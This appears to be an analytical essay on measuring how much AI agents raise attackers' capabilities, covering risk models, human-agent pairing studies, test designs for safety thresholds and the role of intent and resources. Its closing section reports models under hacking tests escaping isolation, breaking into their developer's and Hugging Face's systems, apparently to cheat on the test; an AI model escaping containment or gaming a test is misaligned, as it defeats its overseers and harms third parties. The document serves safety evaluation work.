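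Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The researchers estimated this loss without useful AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI able to solve the hardest tasks they had chosen from two sets of hacking tests. With the 2025 AI, the estimated risk rose most for the hobbyists' emails and fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies.

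Most of the numbers came from a language model. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. When both sources covered the same scenario, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the overall increase in risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on Claude's.

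The apparent fall in risk for some attackers comes partly from this method. Claude reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones. If the original range includes a small chance of enormous losses and the new one doesn't, the average falls even when the most likely outcome stays the same.

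Nine scenarios are also too few to rule out a link, because a correlation across so few data points has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The type of attack tends to change with the attackers' level. For example, sabotage of infrastructure appears only at level 4 and espionage only at level 5, so the models cannot cleanly separate the effect of skill from the effect of attack type.

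Another limitation matters more for novice thresholds, which concern people doing what they previously could not. The models mostly estimate how AI changes what attackers already do. The researchers left out scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and they acknowledge that their approach struggles with attacks that a group does not yet carry out. If a group carries out no such attacks without AI, the increase cannot be expressed as a multiple.

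Two pairs of models covered whether attackers would move on to bigger targets. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the infrastructure pair, more attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones. This is at most weak support for the idea that skilled attackers' attacks become more severe.

### When each case holds

The case for dropping the categories is strongest when an agent can tell whether it has succeeded, can easily retry, and has no one trying to stop it. RAND's challenges met all of these conditions. Expertise matters more when success is hard to recognise, when a failed attempt alerts a defender or uses up scarce materials, or when somebody has to do part of the work by hand. One project can include both kinds of task. For example, a novice's agent might design DNA as well as an expert's, while the novice and the expert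 still get very different results in the laboratory.

The agent's success rate limits how much the operator's skill can matter on a given task. An expert can add at most 45 percentage points to an agent that succeeds 55% of the time, and at most 5 to one that succeeds 95% of the time. As agents improve, novices' and experts' results on existing tests will tend to converge. Experts may still be far ahead on harder tasks outside those tests, so a small gap on an easy test is a poor reason to abandon the categories everywhere.

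Even if an agent gives everyone the same success rate, that rate alone does not show who has become more dangerous. In the invented example, a 55% success rate is a large increase for people who used to succeed 2% of the time, but no improvement for people who already succeeded 60% of the time. Developers therefore still need a baseline for each group, but they can measure it once per task, and again when the baseline tools change, without running a full human trial for every new model. They could then test most new agents alone and reserve human trials for tasks where the operator still makes a large difference.

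## Should the person and the agent be assessed as one actor?

A developer cannot tell from an agent's success rate alone who has become more dangerous, or from a person's training what that person could do with an agent. One option is to assess the person and the agent as one actor. Testers would measure what a minimally skilled operator can achieve with a specific agent, a fixed budget and a time limit, then rate the result on the scale that analysts already use for human attackers.

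The result could be stated on the five-level scale that runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. For example, it might be that a person who can install software and describe a goal in plain language completes most tasks typical of level-3 criminals when given this agent, $500 and two days. The developer would decide in advance which level requires stronger safeguards.

Each of those details affects the result. The agent includes the framework around the model, and the framework made a large difference in Tang and colleagues' contest. Budget and time determine how many attempts the pair gets. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten.

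The proposal is appealing because harm depends on what the person and the agent achieve together. A hospital that loses its records is harmed just as much if the agent found the way in and the person only chose the hospital. The proposal also removes the need to determine who supplied the skill, which investigators often could not do in real intrusions. It can also be applied to people who are experts in one field and novices in another.

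Guru and colleagues come close to assessing the person and the agent as one actor, because their risk score for banned accounts covers both the person and the model's contribution. But they assign that score after the misuse, whereas a threshold has to work beforehand.

A scale for human attackers suits agents less well because agents' skills are more uneven. A criminal group that can break into well-defended networks can usually also hide its tracks, so one level describes it fairly well. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better at attacking networks than at evasion. A novice with such an agent might rate as level 4 at breaking in and level 2 at staying hidden. It would be better to rate each stage of an attack separately, though the weakest stage limits any attack that needs all of them.

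### What to compare the pair with

In the earlier invented example, an agent raised novices' success rate from 2% to 58%, while experts using ordinary tools reached 60%. Suppose last year's agent would have raised the novices' rate to 40%.

| The pair compared with | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same person without AI | +56 points | How much agents have added to what a novice can do |
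| The same person with last year's agent | +18 points | How much the new agent adds to what is already available |
| A human expert with ordinary tools | −2 points | How close the pair is to a familiar kind of attacker |

Depending on the comparison, a developer could truthfully describe this agent as an enormous help to novices, a moderate improvement, or not quite as good as an expert. The comparison therefore has to be chosen before the test.

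A human expert is the most sensible baseline for the threshold, because the scale consists of human attackers and its levels don't change when a new model comes out. The expert has to use the ordinary tools of a stated year. If testers also gave the experts each new agent, the threshold would rise with every release, and the person and agent being assessed might never reach it. The comparison with last year's agent is still useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, but its baseline changes as new agents come out.

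Good expert baselines are hard to get. The larger of the two expert groups in *ABC-Bench* had only 12 people. If seven of 12 experts succeed, the true success rate for experts could be anywhere from about 32% to 81%, a range too wide to show whether a person-agent pair is above or below expert level. But a developer can reuse a good baseline for every new agent, so a larger panel would be worth paying for.

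### When the person makes the agent worse

Adding a person can lower an agent's success rate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks this result down by relative ability. The pair gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better, which is the situation of a novice with a capable agent.

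That evidence is mostly about older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. If results follow a bell curve, the average pair would be at about the 36th percentile of the better one's solo results.

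Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* allowed the comparison with AI alone, and those results varied widely. The agents that read the papers may have misread some, since the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Pairs tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. An attacker who picks the victim and leaves the hacking to an agent divides the work this way, so the average loss may overstate how much such a person would worsen the agent's results.

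A large medical trial gives a better idea of how the loss happens. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Three older chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

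The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of the conversations. Some of the loss therefore occurred because the chatbot lacked information it needed or misunderstood what it was told, but more occurred because people failed to pick out the right suggestion. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details.

The medical trial is a better guide to how novices do laboratory work with AI than to how they hack with an agent, because the agent reads the computer's output itself.

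Zhang and colleagues also found that novices using AI could do worse than the AI alone in computer-based biology. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the models too little, and novices who deferred to them more tended to do better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI beat the best model by 28% to 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so this result is weak evidence that the novices contributed anything.

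A person can improve on an agent's answers only where the agent is wrong, the person is right, and the pair can tell which of them to believe. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) expresses part of this as the correlation between their errors, which is high when they tend to be wrong on the same questions. For example, if an agent is right 80% of the time and the person is right in half of the remaining cases, the pair could reach 90% at best. If the person is wrong whenever the agent is, the limit is 80%. Novices are probably closer to the second case on technical questions, since they are likely to get wrong whatever a capable agent gets wrong.

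A safety threshold should use the success rate of the novice and agent together or that of the agent alone, whichever is higher. A poor average among novices working with an agent should not be reassuring, because they can learn to stop interfering with it.

### Measuring people with AI, or AI alone

In their January 2026 framework, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety tests should measure what people can do with a model. Tests in which specialists try to extract dangerous output usually end once the specialists succeed, without establishing whether anyone could have used that output. RAND likewise recommends making studies of people working with AI a standard part of cybersecurity assessments.

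The framework requires at least three groups: people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. It then calculates two ratios:

uplift ratio = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone)

synergy ratio = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better)

In the invented example, the agent alone succeeds 55% of the time. The uplift ratio is 58 ÷ 2 = 29, but the synergy ratio is only 58 ÷ 55 = 1.05, so almost all of the improvement comes from the agent. Without the AI-alone group, testers could easily mistake this for successful teamwork.

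If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" and think it deserves the highest level of scrutiny. The idea is sensible, but a small trial could trigger the flag by chance. If 50 novices all fail without AI, their true success rate could still be as high as 6%, and a single success among 50 novices with AI would make the ratio infinite.

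Even finite ratios are not very stable. The framework's review includes two rounds of Anthropic's tests in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. The uplift ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 in the report on that model, but 1.5 for the same model in the next report. A regulator who set a limit at 2 would have reached opposite conclusions from the two reports.

The main objection to testing people is that it takes too long and costs too much. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% would take about 225 people in each group, more than RAND had in its entire trial. RAND published its results eight months after that trial began. A month later, Sperisen and colleagues published results from much cheaper agent tests that used newer models.

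Vaccaro and colleagues accept that developers can't run a large human trial for every model. They propose predicting uplift from a model's scores on ordinary test questions, and running new trials as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set level. This would save a lot of time, but the predictions may be unreliable. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues found that chatbots' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the relevant questions while its users scored below 20%.

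If the agent does the whole task, testing it directly avoids this problem. Its success rate is also a useful lower limit on what a novice could achieve by giving it the same instruction.

The lower limit does not hold if the testers had advantages that a novice would lack. For example, when AISI ran agents on its Zero Energy network, it had switched off the models' safeguards, which a novice would have to get past. A developer may also test the agent with a framework its own engineers built. The limit also does not hold when the task needs something from the operator, such as laboratory work or a convincing phone call to an employee.

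A person working with an agent can also succeed more often than the agent does alone. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave programming tasks to 45 skilled programmers and to the coding assistant Copilot. Copilot alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers alone solved 18.89%, and the programmers with Copilot solved 31.11%. A developer who tested only Copilot would have judged it almost useless and missed how much it helped the programmers.

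Luo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that AI nearly always failed, so the gap is much larger than it would be on typical tasks. They also recruited experienced users of coding assistants, and novices might not have helped at all. They expect better agents to eventually solve some of the tasks alone. Still, the experiment shows that a person and an agent can be capable together even when the agent scores very low alone. An agent-only test under realistic conditions can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but not that it is safely below it.

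### How much help the operator may give

If the operator does too much of the work, the test measures the operator's skill. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a set of tasks in professional software such as engineering and design programs, is an extreme case. It let human experts take over whenever an agent made a serious mistake, fix the mistake, and hand the task back. With this help, one model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 66.7%. That result is useful to an engineering firm, but it shows little about what an untrained person could do with the same model.

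Even small amounts of help can matter. In one condition of *CentaurEval*, a researcher fixed only procedural failures and gave no advice about the task. Copilot's success rate rose from 0.67% to 2.89%, about four times as high, though still low. Sperisen and colleagues gave similar help with hung programs. Most people can restart a program, so a test that banned all such help would understate what the person and agent can do together.

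Testers could limit the number of human interventions, but that number is a poor measure of how much the interventions help. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at different levels of human involvement and found that a larger human share of the work did not reliably improve results more. In one comparison on coding and research tasks, a more active human role led to success on 27 tasks that had failed, but also to failure on 13 that had succeeded.

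An AI model played the human in these tests, so they may be a poor guide to real operators. In the medical trial, simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people. But one well-chosen sentence can clearly help an agent more than an hour of supervision, as the expert's hint to the stuck agent did in the university hacking contest.

It is better to limit the content of the help. The operator could say anything a person of minimal skill would know, as often as they liked, but testers would not supply technical hints.

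*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of working in a hacking competition. Teams in which people directed the AI throughout solved an average of 2.7 challenges, those that relied on autonomous agents solved 5.5, and those that mixed the two solved 7.7. The groups were very small and teams chose how to work, so this is only a hint that occasional steering works best. Still, it suggests that testers should try several levels of help instead of choosing one in advance.

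### A workable test

The first step is to choose harmless stand-in tasks and have human attackers of known ability, such as professional security testers, attempt them with ordinary tools. Their results place each task at a level on the human scale. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that a stand-in predicts performance on related tasks, and would accept one that explains a quarter of the variation in that performance. That is a low standard for a safety decision, so it would be wise to use several different tasks for each level.

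Next, the developer runs the agent alone, with one fixed instruction, the stated budget and a framework that anyone can download. The developer can afford to repeat this many times, since 200 runs would cost about $34,000 at the typical price of a Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the agent alone reaches the threshold, the developer can skip the human groups and apply the safeguards.

If it falls short, the developer recruits operators who can install ordinary software and write a clear request but have no training or work experience in the harmful field. Testers should record the operators' experience with AI separately, because it may affect the results. They should also give the operators time to practise with the agent on unrelated tasks, since real attackers would practise too. Real attackers would also be motivated, so it makes sense to pay operators extra for success. Most of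 the people who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues received an hourly wage with no such bonus.

The developer then assigns the novices at random to three levels of help and adds a group of experts.

| Group | What the operator may do |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | Nothing after the fixed instruction |
| Novices, restarts only | Install the agent, restart it and reconnect it |
| Novices, scripted answers | Also answer the agent's questions from a prepared sheet, and tell it to continue or try another approach |
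| Novices, free use | Anything they can think of |
| Experts, free use | Anything they can think of |

Members of the scripted-answer group all give the agent the same help, so testers can repeat the experiment with a later agent. The free-use group is less controlled but closer to real use. If it does worse than the agent alone, the novices are interfering. The difference between free-use novices and free-use experts measures how much specialist training still adds.

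Testers also need to record when each intervention happened, what the agent was doing, what the person typed and how long the intervention took. They could reasonably classify these entries using the distinction Wu and colleagues draw between supplying missing information, commenting on the agent's work, and approving or taking over its actions. Xi and colleagues gave no credit for a solution if the team's records didn't show how the team had reached it. The same rule would let testers catch participants who got outside help.

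A record alone cannot show whether an intervention was necessary. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them unaided. A person who stepped in after every error would often get credit for a recovery the agent would have made anyway. On a simulated network, testers can check this by saving a copy of the whole system just before each intervention and letting the copy continue without help. If the copy usually succeeds too, the operator contributed little.

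### What would count as crossing the threshold

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on tasks that level-3 attackers complete 60% of the time without AI. The model would cross it if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate reached 50% for the agent alone or for any of the three groups of novices.

In a group of 60 novices, 25 successes would count as crossing the threshold. The success rate would be 42%, but the interval would run from 30% to 54%, and its upper end is above the threshold. With 21 successes, the interval would run from 24% to 48%, and the group would be just below the threshold. This rule deliberately accepts some false alarms, on the view that missing a dangerous model is worse. It also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, since a larger sample narrows the interval and makes it easier to show that a model is below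 the threshold.

This threshold concerns people of minimal skill, so the experts' results would not count towards it. A high score among experts alone would fall under a separate threshold on help to experts.

A model just below the threshold may later cross it as people learn to use it better or someone releases a better framework for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes leaving a safety buffer, so that a developer acts when a model comes within a certain distance of a dangerous capability. With a buffer of 15 percentage points, for example, stronger safeguards would apply at 35% instead of 50%. Nobody has good data on how quickly novices improve with agents, so any figure would be a guess at first.

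### Responsibility

Treating the person and the agent as one actor is a way to measure danger, and it doesn't shift blame from the person to the software. Guru and colleagues describe the Chinese espionage campaign as "human intent, AI execution". The people who gave the orders are responsible for the attack even if they couldn't have carried out any of it themselves. The developer is separately responsible for providing safeguards that match what the person and the agent can do together.

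## If the agent supplies the skill, do intent and resources decide who can do harm?

A person who relies on an agent for skill still has to want to cause harm, get access to the agent and obtain whatever it can't supply. If anyone can buy the same skill for a few dollars, these other conditions should explain more of the difference between people who can do serious harm and people who can't. How much more depends on which barrier is stopping people now.

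### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the barrier that currently stops someone. Removing any other barrier makes no difference while the binding one remains. A person with flour and a recipe but no oven cannot bake a loaf by finding a better recipe.

CSIS explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a specific harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specific actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Most actors already have some of these resources, and AI adds others, but lacking even one can still keep the outcome out of reach. For example, AI can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply the centrifuges. The same model might therefore help a state programme a great deal and leave a novice about as far from a weapon as before.

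A recent biology experiment shows how many barriers can remain even when AI supplies part of the skill. Researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 working viruses. CSIS points out that the work also required expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice gains far less from the AI than a laboratory that already has all of these.

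Real barriers are rarely absolute, so estimating the chance of getting past each one and multiplying those chances is more accurate. In the DNA-joining task described earlier, giving everyone a workable plan might have raised the success rate from 16% to about 41%, but no further, because bench skill would then have been the limit.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to model attacks, with the qualification that some barriers can be passed in more than one way. If either of two independent routes is enough, and each works 30% of the time, the chance of getting past the barrier is 51%. An analyst who considers only one route will overestimate the barrier's strength.

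### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues propose setting thresholds for misuse by expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success.

As in the nine cyber risk models described earlier, the harm that AI adds is the difference between the harm done with it and without it. Skill mostly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. Intent affects the number of attempts, and resources can affect both, as well as how much harm a successful attempt does.

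Suppose 100 novices and one expert are willing to attack, and each makes one attempt. Under the invented success rates from the earlier comparison, each novice has a 2% chance of success without AI and 58% with an agent, while the expert has a 60% chance without AI and 75% with an agent.

| Situation | Successes without agents | Successes with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 willing novices and one willing expert | 2.6 | 58.75 |
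| The novices also have expert skill | 60.6 | 75.75 |
| Half of the novices are no longer willing | 1.6 | 29.75 |

Giving the novices expert skill would multiply the number of successes by 23 without agents, but would add only 29% with them. Halving the number of willing novices when they have agents, by contrast, would remove about half of the successes. The expert's share of successes falls from 23% without agents to about 1% with them.

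Halving any factor in a multiplication halves the result, so the formula alone doesn't make intent more important than skill. But the success rate can't exceed 100%, a limit that doesn't apply to the number of attempts. Once agents have raised the success rate to 58%, further skill can't double the harm.

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cybercrime, using an outside estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this among ten types of attack and five levels of attacker, from low-skill people who attack in large numbers to states. For phishing that steals login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, for a total of $80 billion. With an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they assume 20% more attempts, and these additional attempts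 succeed 12% of the time, causing another $19.2 billion in damage.

Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is publicly available. The two lowest levels of attacker account for 73% of that, and the top two for less than 1%.

Apart from the $500 billion, nearly all the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative estimates, which they warn against using for release decisions without independent validation. The total depends heavily on how many extra attempts they assume. On their figures, even a model that never completed AISI's 32-step attack would add about $49.9 billion, because the estimate for low-skill attacks doesn't depend on that test. They also count only the new attempts. If existing phishers also improved from 10% to 12%, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. But they leave out AI's help to defenders, which could reduce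 the total considerably.

The researchers then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, and the other factors are also their estimates.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
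| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The range for vetted users reflects Anterola and colleagues' assumption that low-skill attackers will rarely pass the checks, while a state can pose as a legitimate customer. If they are even roughly right, controlling access would reduce harm far more than any plausible change in users' skill. But nobody has measured how well these checks work against determined attackers.

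### When the number of attackers stops mattering

In the invented example, each person makes one attempt. Anterola and colleagues warn that fully autonomous agents could let a single attacker make orders of magnitude more attempts, so the number of attacks would depend more on what AI can do and less on how many people are willing to attack. They may be underestimating the harm, because they treat extra attempts as a fraction of today's number.

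This would also weaken the case for focusing on intent. Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerable targets and each of the 100 novices can run enough agents to attack 50. Together they could make 5,000 attacks, more than enough to reach every target. If half of the novices lose interest, the rest can still make 2,500, which is also enough. The number of vulnerable targets now limits the harm, so fixing their software would reduce it more than deterring half of the attackers.

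Intent and resources could decide who can do harm in cybercrime, where many people are already willing to attack. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Intent and resources are much less likely to be enough for weapons that need scarce materials, because an agent can't keep trying when it has supplies for only one attempt.

### Why so few groups have sought mass-casualty weapons

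Willingness to kill large numbers of people with chemical or biological weapons appears rare. Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, observes that only a handful of the hundreds of terrorist groups in the previous century had used or tried to use any weapon of mass destruction. *Breaking taboos* (2023) likewise finds that only a handful of terrorists' chemical or biological attacks caused mass casualties.

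Forest divides the reasons into practical and strategic ones. These weapons are difficult to build, expensive, dangerous to handle and hard to test, and most groups have struggled to recruit competent scientists. Many groups also have little to gain from them, because conventional weapons serve most of their aims and an indiscriminate attack could repel the supporters they depend on. According to Forest, only Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had the intention, money and ability to develop a sophisticated weapon.

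Forest argues that strategic reasons must matter because the components of such weapons have become more widely available without a meaningful rise in attacks or plots. But if groups had the intent and lacked skilled people, easier access to components would not have produced more attacks either. The record is therefore compatible with a shortage of intent, a shortage of skill, or both, and an agent that supplied the skill could lead to more attacks after decades without a meaningful rise.

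Crude chemical weapons are a better test because Forest considers them easier for some groups to obtain. They too have been rare, which suggests that many groups capable of making them didn't want to. But a group that wanted mass casualties might have rejected a crude weapon as too weak and still wanted a more powerful one.

Most of this evidence also concerns organised groups. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares al-Qaeda with Islamic State, proposes that use depends on a combination of leadership, materials and technical ability. In a group, leaders and specialists must both be willing to pursue such a weapon, so an agent that replaced the specialists would reduce the number of people who have to agree. A person acting alone also has no supporters to lose, so Forest's strategic reasons may restrain individuals less than they have groups.

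### Does ease create intent?

People's intentions depend partly on what they think they can achieve. Forest describes terrorist groups as fairly averse to risk, and argues that the low chance of success with a complicated weapon helps to deter them. If so, some groups that show no interest now would reconsider once an agent made success more likely, and counting only the people who want such a weapon today would miss them.

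*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes this effect in a numerical estimate. The report considers individuals or very small groups who might try to cause an epidemic. It separately estimates how many people could make a suitable virus and how many of them would try in a given year. In the AI scenario, models coach people through laboratory work and help plan the operation, but people still do the work.

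| Group | Able now | Able with AI | Would try each year now | Would try each year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a laboratory biology doctorate | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| People with a science or engineering degree | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of people in the two less specialised groups who try to cause harm. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that this doubling accounts for somewhat under half of the attempts in the AI scenario. The result therefore depends heavily on whether more people try when causing harm becomes easier, even though the assumed rates remain tiny.

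Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out such a project, excluding those the authorities would stop, would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try. A threshold based only on how many people a model enables would overstate the increase in risk in this case.

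Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI attracts new attackers, including some who attempt attacks beyond their ability and mostly fail. Neither work measures this effect directly. Surveys before and after a model's release would probably not help, because a change of 0.03 per million is too small to detect and would-be attackers have strong reasons to lie. In cybercrime, where attempts are common, researchers could look for a rise in first-time attackers after a capable agent becomes available, though they would have to distinguish new criminals from experienced ones using new tools.

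### What an attacker still has to pay for

Resources are easier to observe than intent, and a capable agent costs little compared with past plots. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000, and Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on its nerve gas programme.

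The agent at RAND solved all of the hacking challenges for less than $20. Money is therefore unlikely to stop someone from using an agent for this kind of work, though it may still limit how much they can do with it.

Larger computing budgets improve results, which gives rich attackers an advantage. On AISI's 32-step attack, models did up to 59% better when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of the improvement levelling off. But success grows with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in spending brings roughly the same gain. If moving from $20 to $200 adds ten percentage points, the next ten points cost another $1,800 and the ten after that another $18,000.

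Permission to use the model may matter more than money. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes a cyber-permissive model for verified defenders, and a criminal with plenty of money but no convincing identity may be unable to get access to it. This barrier may be temporary. Zhang cites an estimate that downloadable models are six months to a year behind the best restricted ones. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many outside models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. Once a model can be downloaded, its developer can no longer withdraw it, monitor its use or check who has it.

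An agent can't download materials or facilities. Zhang separates what an attacker already has from what they could buy. A researcher with little money may have access to a university laboratory, while a wealthy outsider may have to spend months setting one up. The university can also withdraw the researcher's access, a risk that someone who owns a laboratory doesn't face. For work that needs a laboratory soon, a threshold that considered only money would wrongly rank the outsider as better equipped than the researcher.

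Preparation time also varies widely. Among 272 terrorism cases in the United States with usable dates, a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less to prepare and a quarter took 286 days or more. Agents can shorten the computer work, but they can't speed up a delivery or make cells grow faster. A plot that still takes months gives suppliers, acquaintances and the police more chances to notice it.

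Using an agent for cyberattacks on weakly defended targets costs so little that a lack of money or skill is unlikely to stop many attackers. In biology, the ability to do harm probably depends more on laboratory access, time and bench skill than on knowledge.

### Six dimensions of an attacker

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind along six dimensions before testing a model. The taxonomy is meant especially for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because those developers cannot correct a mistake after release.

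| Dimension | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into existing services | Extends what anyone thought possible with AI |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a very small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
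| Money | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time | Less than 24 hours | More than six months |

Prior knowledge is still on the list, but it is no longer the main variable. Zhang keeps it because it determines what a person needs from AI. For example, a radicalised graduate researcher might have training in microbiology, access to a shared laboratory, very little money and several months to spare. This person needs help with planning more than facts, so Zhang suggests testing the model with trained biologists on planning tasks. Zhang's other example is a group of five criminals with rented infrastructure and moderate funds, who know little about their target and want to be paid within days. They need AI to supply the missing knowledge. A policy that called both "moderately capable" would hide this difference in what they need.

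The taxonomy helps expose assumptions that companies leave unstated. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that some name only a type of harm and never describe the attacker. Magic, which makes coding models, gives an unusually specific description of a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Another developer could reproduce that test, but couldn't reproduce one that describes the attacker only as "well-resourced".

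However, the six dimensions allow 12,500 profiles, and Zhang doesn't rank or weight them. A developer would have to choose a few, perhaps by asking which plausible attackers lack only what the agent supplies. Zhang also rates each dimension separately, but an agent can change several at once. Someone who downloads a public agent framework gains some technical ability with AI, and may also gain knowledge of the field and need less time. So it would make sense to rate the person with and without the agent, to see which dimensions still limit them.

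The taxonomy rates only capacities and leaves out intent, though Zhang's examples mention ideology and financial gain. It can help a developer judge what a person could do if they tried, but estimating how many people will try requires another method.

### Can anyone estimate intent before release?

A natural objection to using intent in a threshold is that developers can't measure it. They can observe volunteers' skill in a laboratory, but nobody can recruit a representative sample of future terrorists.

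To set a threshold, a developer needs to know roughly what share of capable people would try to cause harm, not what any individual intends. Righetti shows how to estimate this share from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews with experts and a forecasting survey. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his model and gave their own figures. In the AI scenario, their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.6%, compared with Righetti's 1.05%.

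That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's model and were working with its structure. Righetti's estimate for the AI scenario is also very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75%, an 85-fold difference.

A developer could instead start from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose it will tolerate one extra successful attack per century, and its agent would give a million more people a 50% chance of success. The agent would exceed that limit if more than one in 50 million of these people tried each year. Righetti estimates the share at about one in 17 million for science and engineering graduates with AI, so the agent would need stronger safeguards. Someone who disagreed would have to argue that the true share was less than a third of Righetti's estimate, and nobody has the evidence to establish that.

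An estimate of intent can't justify relaxing a safeguard when the answer depends on such a small difference. It is more useful when the difference is large, as between phishing, which people attempt millions of times a year, and epidemics, which almost nobody has tried to cause. Skill-based thresholds also depend on assumptions about intent, because a company that worries about novices making weapons assumes that some would try, without saying how many.

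### The Hugging Face incident had no malicious operator

Intent and skill usually both belong to a person, but no one asked for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models found ways out, compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems, and then entered Hugging Face's. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported this as a case of AI going rogue. OpenAI later gave a more ordinary motive, saying the models were trying to cheat on the test.

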